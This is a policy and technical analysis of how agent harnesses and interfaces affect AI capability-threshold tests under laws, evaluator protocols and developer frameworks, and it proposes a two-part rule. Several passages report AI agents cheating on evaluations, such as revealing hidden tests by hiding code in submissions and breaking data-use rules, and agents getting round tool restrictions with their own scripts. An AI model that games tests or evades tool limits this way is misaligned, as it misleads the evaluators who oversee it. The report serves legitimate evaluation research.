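Clean grading can't detect a false solution inside the submitted code, so Dan and colleagues also inspect the code and the logs. This inspection is particularly important when evaluators run an agent many times and keep its best result. In the flight-delay experiment, only 10 of 312 runs broke the rules on how agents could use the data, but those 10 included the seven highest scores.

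## What evaluation rules and autonomy proposals now say about the interface

None of the main laws on advanced AI specifies whether developers should test a model through a shell, a set of typed tools or a screen. The EU's code of practice comes closest, because developers who sign it agree to use state-of-the-art methods to bring out a model's abilities, including the choice of harness and tools. Independent evaluators are more specific. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, chooses a harness for each model, and Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard publishes the harness with every score.

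### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Under *Article 51*, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, or if the European Commission decides that it belongs there. The Commission must consider the criteria in *Annex XIII* (2024), which begin with the model's number of parameters, its training data and the computation used to train it.

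Point (e) of the annex concerns the interface more directly. It covers the model's level of autonomy and "the tools it has access to", a phrase that also appears in Recital 111 of the Act's preamble. The European Commission notes in its guidance on AI agents that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in designating a model.

A model doesn't come with a fixed set of tools, however. Its developer may supply some, a customer may connect others, and anyone who writes a harness can add a shell. The criterion could refer to any of these. It also sets no minimum level of autonomy, so a tester couldn't show by experiment that a model had reached the threshold. The Commission weighs autonomy and tools along with the other items on the list.

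Once a model is in the class, its developer has to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers may choose to sign, gives more detail on how. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3.2 of the code requires elicitation methods that minimise the risk of underestimating a model. Examples include changing the harness, tools, prompts and amount of computation a model may use during a test. The methods must also match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the setting in which the developer expects others to use it.

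These last two conditions can call for different interfaces. A bank may plan to use a model through a dozen typed tools for looking up accounts, while a criminal with access to the same model would probably give it a shell. In the notation used earlier, the misuse condition concerns the highest S(m, i, T, b) over all interfaces i that a capable attacker could build, and the expected-use condition concerns the value for the bank's own interface.

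The code would rule out the simplest way of avoiding a threshold, which is to lower a model's score by testing it only through screenshots and clicks, at least if attackers could get a shell. But two careful evaluators could still choose different harnesses, get different scores, and both argue that their methods were state of the art.

### State laws and federal guidance in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar requirement from January 2027. Neither law prescribes an interface or an elicitation standard, so developers choose both.

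SB 53 includes a form of autonomy in its definition of catastrophic risk, which covers cyberattacks and certain crimes that a model commits with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Because the definition describes conduct rather than a level of performance on a set of tasks, a developer has to decide which test results would suggest that a model could behave this way, and through which tools.

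Federal guidance is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), invited comments on a draft, NIST AI 800-2, until March 2026. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI says consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations are only beginning to emerge. Princeton researchers sent CAISI their findings on how reliably agents perform in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

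An international best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI-testing bodies, does not cover agent evaluations. It refers readers to other sources, including AI 800-2 and a METR protocol, for agent reliability, harness design and the set-up of the sealed-off test environment. CAISI describes agent evaluations as tests of whether a model can use tools in a loop to solve complex problems, which assumes an interface with tools but no particular one. CAISI also warns that agents can use their tools to cheat, and it has built software to search its past transcripts for examples.

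### How METR chooses a harness

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent should succeed with a given probability. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the agent's results on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The curve can be written as

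P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half.

METR begins an evaluation by using a small set of development tasks to choose a harness for the model, such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code or Codex, and to fix faults that cause false failures. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set. Choosing the harness on separate tasks keeps a lucky score from inflating the published figure, though METR may choose the wrong harness because the development set is small.

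The human completion times depend on the interface too. METR generally gives the people who attempt its tasks the same instructions and means of acting as it gives the agents. If a task would take an expert two hours in a familiar code editor but three in the test environment, it counts as a three-hour task, and an agent that solves it gets a longer time horizon.

### METR's comparison with Claude Code and Codex

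METR tested whether Claude Code and Codex beat its own harnesses and published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex*. Many people had expected the two products to do better because Anthropic and OpenAI had put so much work into them.

ReAct is a simple loop like mini-SWE-agent's. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and a further group rates the proposals. The harness carries out only the highest-rated action. Codex is also a simple loop, but its file editor is more sophisticated than ReAct's. In Claude Code, the main agent can start subagents to search the code or plan. Both commercial harnesses have much longer prompts than METR's.

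METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex. It used bootstrapping, which recalculates the result many times on random redraws of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the redraws, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. The GPT-5 result suggests Triframe did better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so each native harness was compared with the METR harness that seemed to suit the model best.

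METR looked for problems that might have lowered the native harnesses' results. The scoring software had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored those runs. Because Claude Code might also have needed more tokens than ReAct, METR raised Claude Code's token limit from 8 million to 32 million, but the estimated time horizon barely changed.

The transcripts suggest a different reason why the native harnesses had no advantage. Developers built them mainly for people who check in on the work, but METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended with a report and offered to do more, although there was no user. In one task with a limited number of queries, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code several times used most of them in an automated script that didn't print the results.

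METR concluded that the choice of harness doesn't make "a huge difference" to these models' time horizons, but a smaller difference could still matter to a threshold. For instance, METR thought that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might do better in that harness, but doubted that its time horizon would more than double. If β is 1, a doubling, which looks moderate on METR's scale, would raise success on tasks at the old horizon from 50% to 67%.

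The comparison also covers only two models from 2025, and newer models such as GPT-6.1 Terra have scored nearly ten points lower outside their native harness. METR saw no major gain from native harnesses in earlier, smaller checks with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It plans to repeat the comparison as new models appear.

The interface's effect on measured ability came up again in the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a blog post critical of the time-horizon measure. One commenter wrote that GPT models are generally thought to do better in Codex, and another pointed out that METR had found no significant difference. Someone replying on METR's behalf accepted a more basic criticism, that the suite had too few long tasks, and said the true time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was beyond what METR could measure accurately.

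### When cheating matters more than the harness

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much other decisions can affect a time horizon. OpenAI had supplied a guide to setting up the Codex harness, but METR (2026) reported cheating rates from its own ReAct harness. In that harness, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested. In some cases, the model revealed the hidden tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions.

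The estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, with the same model and harness. METR didn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model fell short of the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, but based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress.

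METR believes that the prompts in a harness and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the harness may have contributed to the cheating. A rule that covers only the tools would leave out the prompts and wording.

In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Better file-editing tools would probably do little to help a model that can't tell which evaluation is worth building.

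### Inspect and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

METR now runs its evaluations in Inspect, open-source software from the UK AI Security Institute. Inspect's general-purpose agent, also called ReAct, runs a model in a loop until the model calls a function to submit its answer. The evaluator chooses the model's other tools. Inspect's own tools include bash, Python, a text editor and computer use, and a companion package runs Claude Code and Codex. Two laboratories could therefore both report results from "Inspect's ReAct agent" even if one gave the model a shell and the other gave it the computer-use tool. They would also have to list the tools to specify the interface.

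Each entry on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard pairs a model with a harness and gives the pair's cost and accuracy. For their 2025 paper on the leaderboard, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues at Princeton made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. On many of the benchmarks, they ran models both in a general harness and in one written for that kind of task.

One of the leaderboard's benchmarks, CORE-Bench, tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, the harness written by the benchmark's team, and 78% in Claude Code. METR found no difference between Claude Code and ReAct for the same model. The two results are compatible because METR compared Claude Code with a different harness on different tasks, but they show that a finding that "the harness doesn't matter" holds only for the harnesses compared.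 Opus 4.5 would have crossed a 50% threshold on CORE-Bench in Claude Code but not in CORE-Agent.

The SWE-bench team takes the opposite approach in its bash-only ranking, where every model uses the same simple harness. The team identifies the interface as clearly as the Princeton leaderboard does, but does not try to find the best interface for each model.

### What the developers' frameworks require

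The leading developers' rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards usually call for a serious attempt to bring out its abilities. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) calls for tests with the best available harnesses, to approximate what an attacker could get from the model. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework aims to give models a suitable harness and other additions, so that tests also cover the systems people are likely to build with them. Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy told evaluators to allow for the gains a realistic attacker could get from a better harness, further training or expert prompting.

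All three are closer to the EU code than to a standardised test. They set a standard of effort and let the company decide what meets it. Even a rule that named a product wouldn't keep the interface constant for long, because developers keep changing their harnesses. OpenAI, for example, updated Codex when it released GPT-6 Astra.

Reported results can be just as general about the interface. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The card's overview explains this as the ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws without step-by-step guidance "with the right tools and access". On this reading, a model meets the threshold if it shows the ability through any suitable interface, even if it would fail through most others. The card is more specific about a test of the model's behaviour. OpenAI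 simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some assessments of AI research ability focus on the effect on a whole company instead. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) examined whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at the company. METR had access to the model for ten working days and tested it on five tasks, including a contest to speed up the training of a small language model. METR said this work wasn't meant to check compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

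A threshold based on acceleration does not require choosing one interface for a test, because it depends on how much faster researchers work with the tools they already have. However, the acceleration itself is hard to measure. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey as part of its evidence. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. An acceleration threshold may describe what matters better than a benchmark score does, but it is harder for an outsider to check.

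### Proposals to limit autonomy

Some writers want to limit how autonomous AI systems may become, not just add safeguards when systems reach a certain level. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger comes from systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants companies to build "Tool AI" instead, meaning systems that people use as tools and that lack this combination. The term does not refer to an AI system's ability to call tools.

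Aguirre's firmest proposed limit is a cap on computation of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it. An inspector could check this without testing the model's autonomy, and so without choosing an interface.

Aguirre's other proposed rules would need a test, because they impose stricter safety requirements on systems that are strong in more of the three properties, and strict legal liability for those strong in all of them. He describes autonomy as independence of action. To test for it, a regulator would have to specify a set of tasks, a budget, a required success rate and an interface. The interface alone could then decide whether a system counted as strong in autonomy, as the office-work scores of Claude Opus 4.8 suggest.

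Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face define autonomy in a way that is easier to apply. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), they set out five levels, based on how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second level, the model decides which branch of the program runs, at the third which functions to call, and at the fourth whether to continue for another step. At the top level, which they argue nobody should build, it writes and runs new code.

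The scale mainly classifies the interface, so a tester could place most agents on it by reading the harness's source code, without running any tasks. Mini-SWE-agent reaches the top level with any model, even one too weak to fix a bug, because it runs whatever commands the model writes. An agent with a catalogue of typed tools sits one level lower, even if its model is far more capable.

The boundary is also easy to get around. A screen agent, which seems to belong below the top level, can open a terminal window and type a program. On business tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed as well with the single `api_call` tool that Bechard and colleagues gave it as with a shell, although it couldn't run its own code with that tool. A ban on the top level would therefore restrict how an agent acts, which may be worthwhile for other reasons, but it wouldn't cap how much work the agent can do unaided.

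The texts and organisations differ both in how they treat the interface and in whether they ask for a model's best performance:

| Text or organisation | Interface | Best-effort elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, *Annex XIII* | None named, but tool access is a criterion | Not part of the criteria |
| EU code of practice (European Commission) | Must match likely misuse and expected use | Required of signatories |
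| SB 53 and RAISE Act | The developer's choice | Not required |
| NIST AI 800-2, draft from CAISI | Harness design is among its topics, according to NAAIMES | Voluntary guidance |
| METR | One harness per model, chosen on development tasks | Yes |
| Inspect | The evaluator's choice of tools | The evaluator's choice |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Named beside each score | Not required, but harnesses can be compared |
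| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Best available harness | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Suited to the systems people are likely to build | Yes |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2025) | What a realistic attacker could build | Yes |
| Aguirre | None named, and the firmest limit is on computation | Not specified |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Largely determines the level of autonomy | Not needed to assign a level |

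## Choosing the interface for an autonomy threshold

A threshold test could assume any of five interfaces: a fixed raw shell, a fixed set of curated tools, the developer's native harness, the interface of the product people use, or whichever harness scores best on a declared list that includes a shell and a screen. Using the best-scoring harness comes closest to measuring what a model could do for someone free to choose its tools. Using the product's own interface better measures what that product can do. A rule can use both and attach different duties to each.

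### Five candidates

A threshold rule misses capability if a model stays under the threshold in the test but would cross it with tools that users could easily supply. It raises a false alarm if a model crosses the threshold only by luck, or only with tools that nobody with access to the model can use. A workable rule must also produce comparable scores, be hard to game, be affordable to run and stay current for a reasonable time.

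| Interface | Missed capability | False alarms | Comparability | Gaming | Cost | Ageing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed raw shell | Some, especially on screen work | Few, except for restricted products | High | Moderate | Low | Slow |
| Fixed curated tools | Can be large | Few | High within one catalogue | Easy for whoever writes the catalogue | Moderate | Fast |
| Native harness | Usually small | Few, except for restricted products | Low | Moderate | Low | Fast |
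| Deployed interface | Large if people can reach the model another way | Fewest | Low | Easy if tools can change after the test | One test per product | Until the tools change |
| Best of a declared list | Least | Most, unless corrected for luck | High while the list stays the same | Hardest | High | Moderate |

With a fixed shell, only the model changes between tests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this a locked-harness protocol in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They accept it as valid but note that the ranking holds only for the harness used. This limit matters less when the models' scores are far apart, since *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* found much larger differences between models than between harnesses.

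A simple harness can still considerably understate a model's ability. Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The models scored 52.0 to 55.0% in a minimal harness without error recovery, self-checking or compression of the history, and 60.5 to 65.5% in a harness with all three features. They would therefore reach a 60% threshold only in the second harness. Every run stopped after 50 steps, which may have lowered scores more in the minimal harness. However, in a larger comparison, Liu and Han found mini-SWE-agent and Claude Code equivalent within five points.

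A curated catalogue without a shell can miss much more of an agent's ability. In the office tests by Mak and colleagues, it lowered both models' scores by more than 20 points on one benchmark. In a similar study of business software, a single general request tool closed the whole gap. Whoever writes the catalogue therefore largely determines the score. Catalogues also become outdated quickly, as SWE-agent's special commands did.

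Native harnesses avoid this problem because developers keep them up to date, but they are not reliably the best. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested five models on the same 570 cases, both in Inspect and in the harness associated with each model's family, with three runs per case in each harness. DeepSeek scored 4.4 points higher in its own harness, GLM scored 6.8 points lower, and Claude, GPT and Qwen showed no clear difference. Similar averages can still hide many differences on individual cases. On 134 cases, Qwen succeeded in at least two of its three runs in one harness but not in the other. Requiring native harnesses also lets developers change the test by updating their software.

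Testing an agent through its deployed interface produces the fewest false alarms, because it measures the system people use. But the deployed interface is clearly defined only for a finished product. When a company sells access to a model through an API, its customers choose the tools, and some will add a shell.

Under the best-of-list rule, a developer gains nothing by including a weak harness, because a low score can't reduce the maximum. The list should include a harness with both a shell and a screen, because some tasks need both. It should also include simpler harnesses, because an extra tool sometimes makes a model do worse. Longer lists cost more to test. In *Finding the Right Fit*, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per Terminal-Bench task in Pi and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness. Testing it in both cost more than five times as much as using Pi alone, and Pi had the higher score.

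"Best score" has to mean the score in the best single harness, not the number of tasks solved in at least one harness. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, counting tasks completed in either Codex or OpenCode would raise DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 29% to 38%.

### Two models and a 50% threshold

Suppose a duty begins when a model solves half of the 63 Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks in *Finding the Right Fit*, which means 32 tasks. The harnesses in the study match four of the candidate rules roughly:

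| Rule | Harness used | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Over the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw shell | Pi | 30.2% | 60.3% | GPT |
| Curated tools | OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | Claude |
| Native harness | Claude Code or Codex | 49.2% | 55.6% | GPT |
| Best of the list | OpenHands for Claude, Pi for GPT | 57.1% | 60.3% | Both |

Pi adds three file tools to bash, and OpenHands includes a terminal alongside its editor and task tracker, so neither is a pure example of its interface type. None of the harnesses had screen tools on these tasks. The table has no row for the deployed interface because the answer depends on the product.

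A developer free to choose the interface could keep Claude below the threshold by testing it in Pi, or GPT by testing it in OpenHands. The best-of-list rule prevents both.

The result is still uncertain. With one run per task, the 95% confidence interval is about 45 to 69% for Claude's best score and 48 to 72% for GPT's. Two of the scores below the threshold, GPT's in OpenHands and Claude's in Claude Code, missed it by one task, at 31 out of 63.

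### The cost of taking a maximum

Picking the highest of several noisy scores favours the harness that got lucky. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the size of the error when the candidates are all equally good:

overstatement = σ × m

Here σ is the standard error of each score, and m is the average of the largest of k random draws from a standard normal distribution. For four draws, m is about 1.03. If a model's true success rate is 50% in every harness, the standard error with 63 tasks is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 63), or 6.3 points. The best of four scores will therefore be about 6.5 points too high on average, even though the choice of harness makes no difference.

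That figure assumes the four errors are independent. They usually aren't, because every harness faces the same tasks, and an unusually easy set raises all four scores together without favouring any of them. What matters is how often the outcomes differ. If two harnesses give different results on a share d of n tasks, the overstatement is roughly

m × √(d / 2n)

With Liu and Han's median of 13% for d, the overstatement falls from 6.5 points to 3.3.

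Even the smaller error can trigger a duty. A model that would solve 45% of such tasks in any of the four harnesses has about a 21% chance of reaching 32 out of 63 in a single harness. The chance that it reaches 32 in at least one of the four is about 62% if the errors are independent, and nearly 40% if any two harnesses disagree on 13% of tasks. Regulators might accept some false alarms for the sake of caution, but using the highest score without correction also penalises thorough testing, because a developer who tries ten harnesses has more chances of a lucky score than one who tries two.

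Adding tasks reduces the overstatement, but slowly. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, prove that it shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, while bringing the overstatement for four equal harnesses below one point would take about 2,650 with independent errors, or 690 with 13% disagreement.

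Xu and colleagues also estimated the bias on public rankings. On SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries and 500 tasks, they estimate that the top score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 rises in that ranking's top score in 2025 were smaller than that estimated error. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated error in the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

In the Terminal-Bench example, subtracting the full 6.5 points would leave Claude at 50.6% and GPT at 53.8%, both still above the threshold. This correction is probably too large for Claude, because its harnesses clearly differed in quality, and when one harness is actually better, less of its lead is due to luck.

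### Choosing on one task set and scoring on another

The simplest remedy, which METR already uses, is to choose the harness on one set of tasks and score it on a different set. If a harness did well on the first set by chance, that advantage should not carry over to the second.

The two sets must be properly separate. When Yao and colleagues tested how well a choice of harness carried over to new tasks, they kept tasks with the same grading template on the same side of the split. Otherwise, a harness that suited one template would have scored higher on both sides.

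A split also saves money. Suppose a tester has 500 tasks and four harnesses. Running every harness three times on every task takes 6,000 runs. Choosing the harness with one run on each of 100 tasks, then running the winner three times on the other 400, takes 1,600 runs. The choice will sometimes be wrong, because if two harnesses get different results on 13% of tasks, the standard error of the gap between them on 100 tasks is about 3.6 points. But a wrongly chosen harness will usually be only slightly worse than the best one.

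With 63 tasks, a single split would make the score too imprecise, because scoring on 31 of them gives a standard error of 9 points, instead of 6.3 for the full set. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use every task. The tester freezes a shortlist of harnesses, then splits the tasks many times, each time choosing a harness on one part and scoring it on the other, and averages the results. The method was developed for comparing prompts and small programs, but it would work for harnesses too. The average estimates how well this way of choosing a harness works on new tasks, which can be slightly below the score of the truly best harness. The paper's method gives higher weight to better candidates instead of picking one, and its mathematical guarantees don't directly cover a rule that simply takes the top score.

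Another option is to estimate the bias and subtract it. To estimate it, Xu and colleagues repeatedly draw smaller random samples of the tasks, find the winner in each, and measure how far its score in the sample exceeds its score on the full set. They checked the method by ranking models on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

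### Regulating the model or the product

Whether to use the best-of-list rule or the deployed interface depends on what the threshold is for. If it regulates the model, the test should give the model at least a shell, because anyone who can send it requests can do the same. Mini-SWE-agent does this in about 100 lines of code, without retraining the model.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early, general version of this argument in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed ways to improve a model that has already been trained, including tools, prompts and agent harnesses. Most of those they could measure raised a benchmark score as much as using five times the training computation would have. Adapting the model typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and some methods needed no further training. Far more people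 can afford this than can afford to train a leading model, so a developer can't control or foresee every improvement. The estimates are rough because they come from other researchers' results and many of the gains apply to only one kind of task.

METR (2024) drew the practical conclusion in its guidelines for testing autonomous abilities. An evaluator should use the best available harness, with at least a command line, and should count the highest-performing version of the agent. METR gives three reasons for not testing a model exactly as it comes:

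- People may modify the model if its developer publishes it, a thief steals it, or the developer's own staff change it.
- Even if the model stays secure, many users will try different prompts and tools, and nobody can easily predict how far they will get.
- A developer could adjust a model so that it fails the particular test while keeping the underlying ability. Active effort by the evaluator makes this harder to hide.

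METR called these guidelines informed guesses that it had not yet tried in a full evaluation. Redwood Research, a safety research group, takes a similar view of what a test is for. Its paper *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on the scores particular models will achieve. A score measured with a narrow catalogue of tools can't serve as an upper bound on what a model will achieve with a shell.

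Adding a shell, however, requires access to the model itself. A customer chatting with a bank's assistant can't attach bash to it, even if the program needed to do so is short. If people can reach a model only through restricted products, its shell score describes what people could do with it after a theft, a leak or a change of policy, not what the public can do today.

One argument for testing the deployed interface is that otherwise companies may get no legal benefit from restricting their agents. If a company limits its agent to looking up orders and drafting replies, its product is less capable, yet the law could impose the same duties on it as on an agent with a shell.

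Several researchers argue for measuring the model and harness together, though they write about evaluation and choosing products, not about law. *Finding the Right Fit* argues for evaluating the model, the harness and the task together. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who studied data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, write that in some cases it makes nearly as much sense to ask which harness someone is running as which model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues consider the objection that separating the two is artificial because customers always use them together. They accept that this describes deployed products, but reply that anyone comparing models still has to isolate the model's contribution.

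A second reply, which matters more for regulation, is that a restriction on tools is easy to remove. A company can add a shell to its product in an afternoon, whereas a new model takes months to train. Some restrictions are also weaker than they look. For example, agents on a business platform got around a limited catalogue by creating and running their own scripts on the server. Restricting a product's tools also doesn't protect the model from theft. A low score through a narrow interface therefore justifies lighter duties on the product only while the restriction holds, and it doesn't justify weaker security for the model.

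### A two-part rule

These arguments support different duties, so a rule can use both measurements. In the notation used earlier, the first part applies to the model:

the largest S(m, i, T, b) over the harnesses i on a declared list ≥ τ₁

Reaching τ₁ would trigger duties that depend on what the model could do in other hands, such as protecting it from theft, testing it for dangerous abilities before release, and controlling who may connect tools to it. The second part applies to each product:

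S(m, the product's own interface, T, b) ≥ τ₂

Reaching τ₂ would trigger duties that depend on what the product does, such as monitoring its actions, requiring human approval for some of them, or carrying extra liability.

If both thresholds were set at 50% of tasks fully completed, Claude Opus 4.8 would just exceed the first, because it completed 50.6% with a shell on the simulated software firm in Mak and colleagues' tests. A product limited to the typed catalogue would stay well below the second, at 24.1%. The developer would have to secure the model, but the company selling the restricted product would avoid the extra product duties unless it added a shell. Companies would therefore still have a reason to restrict their products, and developers could not hide a model's ability by testing it only with a narrow interface.

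The product's test should count a limit on tools only if the company enforces it. Before granting the lighter duties, testers should try to run code or send arbitrary requests through the tool catalogue. The company should repeat the test whenever it adds a tool that can do either, because one such tool can add as much ability as a shell. If the model is sold through an open API, customers can connect any tool, so the second part should use the same list as the first.

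Davidson and colleagues would add a safety buffer, so that protective measures start below the level considered dangerous. The buffer allows for harnesses that are not on the list or have not been invented yet. The spread between harnesses that Yao and colleagues found for most models suggests a buffer of 5 to 10 points. A larger one would cause more false alarms. The buffer should be added after the correction for luck, because an inflated maximum already includes a buffer of unknown size.

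The main drawback is that someone has to test every restricted product that claims lighter duties. However, each product needs testing only in its own interface, and a company that doesn't want the lighter duties could skip the test and accept the full ones. Measuring a model in more than one way isn't new. The blog post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* asked why METR shouldn't measure models both in a common harness and in the products people use, as METR had already done for some models.

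### A sample specification

Existing rules mostly leave the details of a test to the developer or evaluator. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" to accompany every score, with entries for the running environment, tools, context, control of the loop, logging, checking and permissions. The card is for disclosure and doesn't prescribe any settings. A threshold test needs to fix some of them as well. A sample for the model part of the rule, with 500 tasks, might look like this:

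| Item | Fixed by the rule | Reported with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider and reasoning setting | Any change during the test |
| Tools | Four harnesses: bash alone, screen alone, bash with screen, and the native harness | Versions, tool descriptions and the score of each on the selection tasks |
| Timeouts | Five minutes per command by default, which the model may extend to an hour. A stopped command returns a message | Runs that a timeout ended |
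| Output limits | Replies of up to 128,000 tokens, with a prompt to continue after a cut. Long command output goes to a file | Replies cut short, and how the harness shortens history |
| Hints | One short text for all models about the tools, the budget and the absence of a user | The full text |
| Network | Only the model's provider and saved copies of software and documentation | Blocked requests and any attempts to find answers |
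| Budget | The same limits on time and spending in every harness | Score at each level of spending |
| Selection | 100 tasks, one run per harness | The harness chosen, and all those tried |
| Repeats | Three runs on each of 400 other tasks | The average, its confidence interval and the variation between runs |
| Grading | A clean copy of the environment | Runs excluded or repeated, with reasons |
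| Review | Every six months, and sooner after a major new harness | The date on which the result expires |

The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, but if a test leaves any of these items unspecified, its result can change even when the model doesn't. Output limits are easy to overlook. In *Finding the Right Fit*, the researchers raised OpenHands' limit to 128,000 tokens because the default, through the connection they used, would have cut replies off at 16,000. They also warn that the same "high" reasoning setting may give a model different amounts of thinking in different harnesses.

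Under METR's 2024 guidelines, evaluators should give a model hints that would help on nearly all tasks, but not solutions to particular tasks. They should tell it the date, how its tools work and how much of its budget remains, because failures caused by not knowing these things are weak evidence of inability. If a model fails because it lacks a key fact that helps with only one task, that counts as a real failure. Evaluators should fix the general problems even when they appear during the final test.

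A developer could use that freedom to repair and repeat runs to game the result. As a safeguard, under METR's guidelines, removing or repeating runs should never lower the total score, and a substantial drop counts as evidence of manipulation. An outside reviewer can check for this in the transcripts if the developer keeps the excluded runs.

METR checks whether a token budget is large enough by plotting an agent's score as if every run had to finish within a given number of tokens. If the score is still rising at the budget's limit, the budget is probably limiting the agent's score. Harnesses differ greatly in how many tokens they use, so the tester should plot this curve for each one on the selection tasks.

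The rule should use the average of the repeated runs, not the best. In *Beyond Final Scores*, three models' best scores out of three runs differed by at most 3.5 points between harnesses, while Kimi's average rose by 5.5 points when it moved from Claude Code to its native harness. The native harness mainly made Kimi more consistent, which a best-of-three score would hide. With 400 scoring tasks, the standard error is at most about 2.5 points, so a result between 45 and 55% wouldn't clearly show whether an agent had reached a 50% threshold. The rule has to say in advance how to treat such a result. For security duties, regulators might require action once the upper end of the confidence interval reaches the threshold, and for product duties once the average does.

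At the per-task costs in *Finding the Right Fit*, the 1,600 runs would cost about $7,500 for GPT-6 Astra in Pi and $32,000 for Claude Opus 5. Finding 500 suitable tasks would be harder than paying for the runs, especially if each task should take a skilled person a day. A smaller test could use repeated splits, but its interval would be wider.

The test setup needs a review date because new harnesses can raise an existing model's performance, and newer models can become too capable for the tasks to measure. METR now labels its time horizons above 16 hours unreliable because its task set has too few long tasks. At each review, testers should rerun an older reference model with both the old list and the new one. If the model scores higher with the new list, part of any apparent progress in newer models comes from the harnesses.

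In its guidelines, METR also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. A second team can later test that declaration by trying to beat the score. If the team succeeds with a harness that was available during the original test, that test underestimated the model's ability, and that harness belongs on the list.
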